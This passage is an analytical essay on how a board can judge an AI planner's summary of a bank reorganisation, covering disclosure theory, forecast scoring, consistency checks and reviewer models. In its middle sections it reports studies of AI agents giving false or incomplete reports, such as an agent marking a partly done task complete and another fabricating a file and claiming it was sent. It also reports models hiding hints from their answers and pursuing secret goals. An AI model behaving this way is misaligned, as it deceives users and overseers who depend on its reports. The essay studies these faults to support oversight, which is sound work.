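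A board usually has to approve or reject a plan, which changes the calculation. Suppose that it approves any plan it values at 0.2 or more, and that the planner cares only about approval. The planner then reports the effects it foresees if the plan is worth at least 0.2, and stays silent if the plan is worth less. With $p$ at 0.9, the plans it stays silent about are worth 0.24 on average, so the board approves them, although 64% are plans that the planner knows to be worth less than 0.2. With $p$ at 0.99, the plans it stays silent about are worth 0.12 on average, so the board rejects them.

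The switch comes at a $p$ of about 0.94. A board more certain than this can safely treat silence as a reason to refuse. But it will also refuse plans whose value the planner really doesn't know, and these are worth 0.5 on average. If much of the uncertainty about systemic effects is irreducible, such plans could be common, and a board that overestimated its planner would turn down many good ones.

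### How well the model fits a plan

These results rest on strong assumptions, including that the planner can omit information but not lie. In Smith's lecture, an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit keeps disclosures truthful, but no auditor can confirm what a town will look like in ten years. An auditor with access to the planner's records could at most confirm that the summary matches the planner's own forecast.

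The board must also notice an omission to be suspicious of it. In the model, a plan has one value, and the board notices when the summary leaves it out. A real plan has thousands of effects, and a board member who has never thought about local knowledge won't notice that the summary doesn't mention it. So omission is probably easier than the formula implies.

The basic model also assumes that the planner loses nothing by disclosing, but a two-page summary has limited space. Smith presents a version, based on work by Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia, in which disclosure reduces the planner's payoff by $c$. If plans are worth between 0 and 1, the planner then stays silent about any plan worth less than $2c$, even if everyone knows that it is informed. If $c$ is 0.05, for example, it stays silent about plans worth less than 0.1. Limited space can therefore lead the planner to leave out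 bad news, just as readers' doubt about its foresight can.

Smith notes that real managers often disclose bad news, and do so more than these models can explain. They may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits from investors. A planner might have similar reasons for candour if its developers penalised omissions they later discovered. But if an effect took ten years to appear, the penalty would come long after the vote, and the developers would probably have replaced the planner by then.

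The theory also assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld.

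In the worked example, suppose the planner always knows the plan's value, but the board assumes a plan is average, worth 0.5, whenever the summary doesn't state its value. The planner can then withhold the value of every plan worth less than 0.5. These plans are worth 0.25 on average, so the board overrates them by a factor of two. A board that votes on a few large plans a year, and sees their slow effects a decade later, has hardly any chance to learn what its planner's silence means.

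### Whether current models report what they know

Researchers can't yet test how candid a superhuman planner would be, but they can compare what today's AI agents tell users with what the agents saw and did. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or tidying a mailbox. They put the models under pressure, for example with an authority's order that conflicted with the task or a file that wouldn't open. An AI judge checked each report against the record of the run. An honest account of a failure didn't count as deception.

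The rate of deceptive reports ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 2% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, although the judge reached no verdict on about 15% of Astra's runs. The differences suggest that candour depends heavily on how developers train a model, and that advanced models needn't be deceptive.

Of the 414 deceptive runs the judge could classify across the nine models, 343 involved false claims and 69 involved concealment, meaning that the model left out an important fact it knew. In one case of concealment, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. The model added the songs but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task as complete and reported only the additions.

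The true share of concealment may be higher, because omissions are harder to prove than false claims. The judge needs only a contradiction in the record to identify a false claim, but to identify concealment it has to establish that the model knew the fact beforehand and that the report should have included it. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models tested, though it found deception in 16% of its own runs.

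Training could encourage false reports. In one task, a user asked to have a return label forwarded to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task, so a developer who trained a model on that score would be rewarding the false report.

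An earlier test, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), found more concealment in older models. When agents couldn't open the file a user had specified, many searched for another source, answered from it and didn't mention the switch. GLM-4.5 did this in 90% of cases, but Llama-3.1-405B seldom did. In all these tests, the agent left out something it had already seen or done. A planner could more easily leave out its forecast of a slow side effect, because nothing in the record of a run would contradict a summary that omitted it.

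### Reasons that appear only in the working

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for facts that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. He then took 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested and searched them for words related to the hint.

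| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 95% of Step-3.5-Flash's cases but 20% of Qwen3.5-27B's. Young suggests that models leave the hint out of their answers because of training rather than deliberate deception. If developers reward only correct answers, a model may learn to drop a suspicious-looking hint from its answer but keep it in its reasoning, where it is useful.

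Shortening alone could produce much the same pattern, because the reasoning typically runs to thousands of words or word fragments and the answer is far shorter. Models left out hints that involved improperly obtained information more often (63% of cases) than hints that gave a professor's opinion (39%), as one would expect if they omitted what looked bad. But they most often left out the fact that they were following an earlier answer (72%), which doesn't look especially bad. Keyword searches are also crude, since Young's list includes "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which could appear in long reasoning for other reasons.

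*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to judging models by whether they mention a hint, on the grounds that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint and that a model can mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning. The objection weakens any claim about why the models answered as they did. It matters less to a board, which would want to know about a relevant fact in the reasoning whether or not that fact decided the outcome.

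Reading a planner's reasoning would therefore probably reveal more than reading its summary, but not everything. Young reports that an earlier Anthropic study also found that reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often didn't mention what had influenced them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. OpenAI research from 2026 suggests that such reasoning gets harder to monitor as models become more capable, so it may also become less informative.

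### Training models to report on themselves

Developers can also train a model to answer honestly when asked. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave it a task with a goal it had to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though these cost far more.

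Before it was trained to admit small factual errors, the model never admitted to having a secret goal. Afterwards it nearly always did, and it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. The training had apparently made it more candid in general. Further questions brought out 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. The model remained just as willing and able to pursue the secret goal, so the method makes a plan's purpose easier to discover but doesn't improve the plan.

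Multiple-choice questions worked better than open ones, and starting with an open question about the secret led to more denials. Questions about harm worked worst, partly because some of the secret goals weren't obviously harmful. This weakness matters because a board would naturally ask whether a plan will harm anyone. The model could read its secret goal in its instructions, whereas a planner would have to recognise which of its thousands of forecasts was the unwelcome one.

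*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a separate role, called the observer, to a model. The observer runs on the same network as the assistant that does the work, but its only job is to answer questions about the assistant. The researchers first trained it on sample questions and answers about the assistant, then, in a later stage, scored its predictions against the assistant's behaviour. Some predictions concerned how a small change in the prompt would alter that behaviour, and the researchers scored the observer's probabilities on these with the Brier score.

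They compared how well the observer and other methods detected flattery, lies, cheating on programming tasks and similar faults. They used AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| A separate, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
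| A model trained to interpret the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

Two larger models with the same training examples, but no access to the assistant's internal activity, scored only 0.684 and 0.647. Access to that activity therefore seems to help the observer. If this holds for planners, a lender couldn't get the same result by training another company's model to question the lender's own. But the evidence comes from one medium-sized model, and the test for cheating on programming tasks had only 40 examples. The observer also did worse (0.823) when it reasoned at length before answering.

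This kind of training avoids one cause of the SmartVault problem. When researchers score the observer against what the assistant does, the observer gets no extra reward for copying a human's impression of the assistant. Developers might train a planner's summaries similarly, by asking whether its stored forecasts contain a particular effect and rewarding correct answers. They could check those answers on the day of the vote instead of waiting ten years to see what happened to the town. A person or program would still have to name the effect in a question, and the answer would show only what the planner expects, which may be wrong.

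## What a summary can promise under each view

A board that approves a plan from its summary relies on the list of effects and on assumptions about how the planner made that list, for example that the planner looked for side effects and left none out. These assumptions are easier to check if the summary states them as promises.

| Promise | What would make it true | How the board could check it |
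|---|---|---|
| Outcome: the named outcomes will occur | They occur | Wait |
| Calibration: the stated probabilities are calibrated | Events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time | Score the short-term forecasts and test the long-term ones for consistency |
| Search: the planner looked for effects through each listed channel, such as jobs or rival lenders | It made forecasts for each channel | Inspect the record of the search, and test it on plans with known effects |
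| Completeness: the summary includes every material effect the planner expects | No stored forecast of a material effect is missing from the summary | Compare the summary with the stored forecasts, and question the planner |
| Monitoring: the lender will watch for certain signs, and halt or reverse the plan if they appear | Someone measures the signs in time and is able to act | Check the triggers, budget and authority before the vote |

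The completeness promise covers only what the planner expects, so an honest planner with poor foresight can keep the promise and still miss most of a plan's effects. The board also has to define "material" by an effect's total size. For example, the extra quarter-hour of paperwork for each customer adds up to $10 million a year at $20 an hour.

How reliable each promise is depends on how much a planner can foresee. Under the mixed view, a planner can often predict totals and mechanisms, but seldom individual cases, timing or what people will copy from one another.

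| Promise | If foresight is good | If foresight is poor | On the mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Holds for many totals and some particular events | Holds only for direct, early results | Holds for the yearly saving, but not for named firms or dates |
| Calibration | Holds, and separates risky towns from safe ones | Holds where past rates still apply, but adds little to them | Holds for most totals, but is doubtful for new kinds of plan |
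| Search | Holds, and finds most effects | Holds, but misses many effects that matter | Holds, and finds mechanisms more reliably than sizes |
| Completeness | Holds if the planner is honest, and covers most effects | Holds if the planner is honest, but covers few effects | Holds if the planner is honest, and covers directions and rough ranges |
| Monitoring | Holds for reversible steps, as a second line of defence | Holds for reversible steps if someone picks the right signs, and is the main defence | Holds where signs appear before it is too late to act |

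If the planner has poor foresight, it will break most of its promises about outcomes. Its promises about search and completeness will still be true but much less useful, so the board needs to know how good the planner's foresight is as well as whether it kept its promises.

### Scoring forecasts that come due

Some of the planner's forecasts can be checked within months, such as how many officers will resign by June. Suppose it gives a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated events. If it is well calibrated, about 10 will happen, and the number will nearly always be between 4 and 16. If 20 happened, that would be strong evidence of poor calibration. With only 20 forecasts, 4 events would be the same 20% rate but could easily be chance.

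Testing the planner on old plans would be quicker, but its training data may include how they turned out. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that outcomes can leak into such tests in many ways, and that a good test score may not carry over to real forecasting. A planner trained only on old text, like the model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), would avoid such leaks but would have no information about modern banking.

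A good short-term record may also be a poor guide to long-term skill. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that short-term forecasters learn to expect less change than people predict, a habit that may mislead them over longer periods. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports that it is also hard to learn much from past forecasts looking ten or more years ahead, partly because they were often worded too vaguely to judge.

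The lender can at least avoid vague forecasts such as "local knowledge will decline", which nobody can score. It could instead forecast that in 2031 fewer than half of the branches will have an employee who has met the branch's ten largest business borrowers, which anyone could check that year.

### Testing long-term forecasts against one another

The board can test some long-term forecasts before their outcomes are known. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out that people can notice when two of a superhuman system's answers contradict each other, even if they can't tell whether the answers are correct.

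Suppose the planner puts the chance of losing more than $100 million on bad loans within five years at 10%. Asked separately, it gives a 50% chance of a recession in that time, a 40% chance of such a loss if there is one, and a 5% chance if there isn't. These answers imply

$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.225$$

The planner's direct answer was 10%, so at least one of its four numbers must be wrong, though the board can't tell which.

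Even very strong systems contradict themselves. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, on positions with only one legal move. Making that move shouldn't change the evaluation, but in about one position in 2,000 the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In another position, the program's estimate of its winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after it played the move it had recommended. When the language model GPT-4 forecast an event and its opposite, the two probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 11% of cases. It failed a harder test of conditional probabilities 59% of the time.

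Contradictions matter more if they go with inaccurate forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compares violations of ten consistency rules with Brier scores, where higher is worse. One rule requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, to equal the chance of both. On questions from forecasting platforms, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores. For a rule about "A or B", the correlation was only 0.14. Part of the link arises because stronger models tend to be better at both consistency and forecasting. The paper also provides 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, so people can test forecasts for consistency years before the answers are known.

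Newer models pass the simple tests. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on them, as did seven recent models in Potash's *Latent Coherence* (2026). Potash also gave the models a harder test, like the recession example, in which they judged from written records how likely a hidden cause was, such as a careless source, and how likely an event was with and without it. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the answers implied by their own judgments by less than two percentage points on average. Three other models had inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. For every model, answers with large gaps had errors two to five times those of answers with small gaps. A board could therefore use the gaps to decide which forecasts to question first.

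But consistency is weaker evidence once developers aim for it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several studies in which training made models more consistent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a second model read a forecaster's reasoning on related questions and reconciled the answers, which cut inconsistencies by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9%. Another method removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse. A planner could also pass several of these consistency tests by answering 50% to every question.

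Passing all the tests would still not show that the planner had considered local knowledge. The tests also work poorly on forecasts that influence their own outcomes, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge, because more than one such forecast can be correct.

### Asking a second model what is missing

The lender could look for effects the planner missed by giving the plan to a second model and asking what the summary leaves out. If the second model finds nothing, the board should ask how often both models miss the same effects.

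Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that together they behave like one forecaster with some added noise. This probably overstates the problem, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But models also share errors on questions that already have an answer. If $n$ models have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much evidence as

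$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models with a correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5% of the items. Using models from different families may help less than one would hope: *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that neither this nor changing the prompt style removed the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so stronger reviewers could make the problem worse.

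The lender can still benefit from several reviewers if it pools their lists instead of taking a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 91%. But for 98% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models disagree on a legal test, nobody can tell which one to believe without already knowing the answer. A board looking for missing effects needs only one model to mention local knowledge, because it can then ask the officers about it.

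Pooling won't find effects that every model misses. Suppose each model misses 20% of a plan's material effects. If their misses were independent, three models together would miss only 0.8%. But if half of each model's misses are shared by all current models, three models would still miss about 10%. Asking one model to take several roles may not add much variety either. Researchers told Astral Codex Ten that when they ask AI forecasters to adopt the views of people who expect rapid AI progress, the forecasters raise all their estimates about AI without really working out what those views imply.

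The lender could measure a reviewer's skill by deleting a known effect from each of 50 old summaries and counting how many of the omissions it notices. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues used a similar test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), planting 357 errors in 30 scientific papers. The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. Three leading models with the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points, so the choice of reviewer matters a great deal.

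The board could use the result to judge how much reassurance to take when a reviewer finds nothing missing. Suppose 12% of summaries omit a material effect, and the reviewer notices 70% of such gaps and raises no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance that an effect is missing falls from 12% to about 4%. But planted gaps omit effects somebody already knows about, so real gaps may be harder to find. If the reviewer notices only 20% of real gaps, the chance falls to just under 10% when it finds nothing.

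### Stating how often summaries miss something

A summary can also report a surprise rate, the share of comparable past plans whose summaries were missing at least one material effect. A plan counts whether the planner failed to foresee the effect or failed to disclose it, so the lender can calculate the rate without deciding which view is right.

If 12 of 100 comparable plans had such an effect, the summary should give the chance of a surprise as about 12%. With only 100 plans, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 7% to 20%.

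Even if past plans had no unlisted effects, a summary can't justifiably promise that the next plan will have none. Suppose none of 60 comparable plans had an unlisted effect. If the true rate of plans with such effects were $r$, the chance of this record would be $(1-r)^{60}$. That chance falls to 5% when $r$ is about 5%, so the record is compatible with a rate of up to about 5% at the 95% confidence level. Dividing three by the number of plans gives a quick approximation of this upper bound.

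*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thoroughly a study that reports no harm looked for it, how many patients it followed, and for how long. If the lender's reviewers notice only half of all surprises, the upper bound for 60 clean plans is about 10% instead of 5%. The reviewers also need a rule for what counts as a surprise. In one study covered by *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea*, 3.1% of patients had a reaction not listed on the drug's label, but the overall conclusion was that the study had produced no significant new information. A plan can likewise have many unlisted effects, none of them material.

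When effects are slow to appear, an early check makes a record look better than it is. American regulators gave 52 new cancer drugs accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 36 of them (69%) later needed a safety action, usually a new warning. Of those 36, a quarter had their first action within 1.3 years of approval and half within 2.2 years. Checking each drug 1.3 years after approval would therefore have shown a surprise rate of about 17% instead of 69%.

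Other drug effects take even longer to emerge. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a study in which only half of new boxed warnings, the most serious kind, came within seven years of a drug's introduction. Drug regulators collect reports of harm, but nobody does the same for towns that have lost their loan officers. A surprise rate should therefore always be reported with the length of time reviewers followed the plans, because a rate of 12 in 100 within five years reveals little about year ten.

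Unprecedented plans are a harder problem. The lender may have records of 100 reorganisations, but if only three replaced most of a bank's loan officers, those three are the best comparison. Even if none of the three led to a surprise, the upper bound on the rate of surprises is 63%, which is almost useless. A larger set can also mislead if all the plans date from one prosperous decade, because none of them has been through a recession. An old record may also exaggerate the risk if a weaker planner wrote the earlier summaries.

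### Two summaries of the lender's plan

Telling the Future argues that a probability on its own is of little use to someone making a decision, who also needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. The two invented summaries below therefore include some reasons. In the first, the planner can foresee most systemic effects:

> The plan replaces the loan officers in 400 branches with one credit model, which will save $38–42 million a year. The model was trained mostly on data from prosperous years, so in the next recession it will probably underestimate defaults in every region at once. The expected extra loss is $200 million, with a 10% chance of more than $350 million. Within six years, staff will know about half as much about local firms as they do now. The lender will then refuse about 300 sound firms a year that it would accept today. This will eliminate about 2,000 jobs,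 mostly in the 30 towns listed in the appendix. Keeping one officer in each of those towns would prevent most of the losses. Customers will spend an extra 500,000 hours a year on forms. Some borrowers will open extra accounts to raise their scores, which will add $15 million a year to defaults by the third year. The planner forecasts no other effect worth more than $5 million. An auditor has compared this summary with the planner's stored forecasts.

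In the second, the planner is just as honest but can't foresee much beyond the direct results:

> The plan replaces the loan officers in 400 branches with one credit model. It will save $38–42 million a year, and customers will spend an extra 500,000 hours a year on forms. A single model makes the same mistake in every branch, which would have cost between $50 million and $400 million in past recessions. The planner cannot predict when the next recession will come. Staff will lose local knowledge, and borrowers will adapt to the model. The planner's best guide to the cost of these changes is past branch closures, which suggest anything up to $150 million over ten years. The planner searched for effects on customers, staff, rival lenders and local jobs, but not on house prices or local politics. It expects no other effect worth more than $5 million. Of 100 past reorganisations, 12 had a material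 effect within five years that their summaries left out. None of the 100 replaced every loan officer, so the risk here may be higher. The plan will start in 40 branches. The lender will stop the plan there if rivals lend to more than a quarter of the firms the lender refuses, or if branch staff fail a quarterly test on local firms. The lender cannot bring back officers who have taken other jobs.

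The summaries agree on the saving and the paperwork, and both describe how a single model can fail everywhere. They differ most on local knowledge. The first gives the board a figure for job losses, a list of towns and a way to prevent most of the losses, which it can use to improve the plan before voting. The second gives the board only a wide range for job losses and a reason to start small.

Both summaries include the same completeness promise, that the planner expects no other effect worth more than $5 million. In the first, this means other large effects are unlikely. In the second, it means little more than that the planner isn't hiding anything, so the surprise rate follows immediately.

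A summary based on the mixed view would keep the range of recession losses. It would estimate how many firms the lender would wrongly refuse, but would not list the towns. It would use the staff test to measure how fast knowledge was disappearing.

### The cost of choosing the wrong view

The board may adopt the plan everywhere at once if it trusts a promise that the summary lists every effect, even if the planner can't foresee them all. Suppose an unlisted effect would cost $300 million across all 400 branches, but only $30 million if the lender noticed it while the plan covered 40 branches. Trying the plan in 40 branches for two years would give up 90% of two years' savings, or $72 million. Since the trial could avoid $270 million in losses, it is worth $72 million only if the chance of such an effect is above about 27%.

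At a surprise rate of 12%, the trial would cost more than it saved on average. At a rate as high as the cancer drugs', it would easily pay for itself, provided the effect appeared in time. If only a third of such effects appeared within two years, the chance of one would have to be above 80% for the trial to break even. Poor foresight is therefore not always a good reason for a trial. These figures also include only the lender's money, although towns would bear many of the losses.

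The opposite mistake is to accept "unpredictable" as an excuse for withholding a forecast. Suppose the planner estimates a 60% chance of an effect that would cost $300 million, an expected loss of $180 million, but in its summary describes long-run effects only as unpredictable. The board then uses the surprise rate of 12% and expects to lose $36 million. If the plan saves $120 million over three years, the board approves it expecting a net gain of $84 million, when the planner's forecast implies a net loss of $60 million.

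The board can reduce this risk by checking any claim that an effect is unpredictable. If the planner's stored forecasts of similar effects in earlier plans were clearly more accurate than forecasts based on the historical rate alone, the effects were at least partly predictable. The board can also insist on a probability or a range, however wide.

A planner asked for numbers might invent precise ones, but proper scoring discourages this. If the planner knows only that 20% of such towns lose a main employer, an answer of 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, while an unfounded answer of 60% has one of 0.32, which is twice as bad. Scoring can't discourage false precision about effects that take ten years to appear unless the planner also makes similar forecasts that can be scored sooner.

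Experience alone may not correct either mistake. A board that believes systemic effects are unpredictable will blame bad luck for each missed effect, even if the planner had expected it. A board that believes in its planner's foresight may see the same omission as dishonesty and punish an honest planner. Either board needs forecasts that the planner stored before the vote to tell whether it foresaw the effect.

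Accepting the excuse is usually the easier of the two mistakes to guard against, because reading stored forecasts is far less burdensome than delaying a plan for two years. But people must be able to interpret the forecasts. If the forecasts match no human concept, an audit may find no sign of the effect even when the planner predicted it.

### When nobody can reverse the plan

The monitoring promise is useful only if a warning sign appears and the lender acts on it before the damage becomes permanent. Suppose most dismissed officers would come back within a year, but hardly any after three. If the first bad loans take three years to default, the lender couldn't keep a promise to rehire the officers when defaults rise, even if everyone meant to keep it.

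An earlier warning sign can help, such as the quarterly test of what staff know about local firms. The sign should not be something the planner already controls, such as the default rate, which can stay low while the damage grows. The plan may also remove loan officers, who are often the first to hear that a good firm can't get credit.

The lender could also delay the irreversible step of dismissing officers by first running the credit model alongside them for a year, forgoing about $40 million in savings. Keeping 40 officers in reserve would cost only about $4 million a year, but would preserve knowledge mainly of their own towns.

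The lender can't reverse some effects. If a town's main employer closes after losing its credit, changing the lending rules won't reopen it. A rival that shut its own branches in response to the plan may not return. Similarly, withdrawing a drug protects future patients but not those it has already harmed. A summary should therefore list the irreversible steps, with the date of each and the last date the board could stop it. If the planner can't forecast the effects of such a step, the board would have to approve it knowing that it couldn't be undone, whatever the board learned later.

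Refusing such a plan is not always the cautious choice. If the lender will have to close in three years unless it cuts costs, its branches and its officers' knowledge will disappear anyway. The board is then choosing between two irreversible outcomes, so the summary should describe the effects of rejecting the plan as carefully as those of adopting it.
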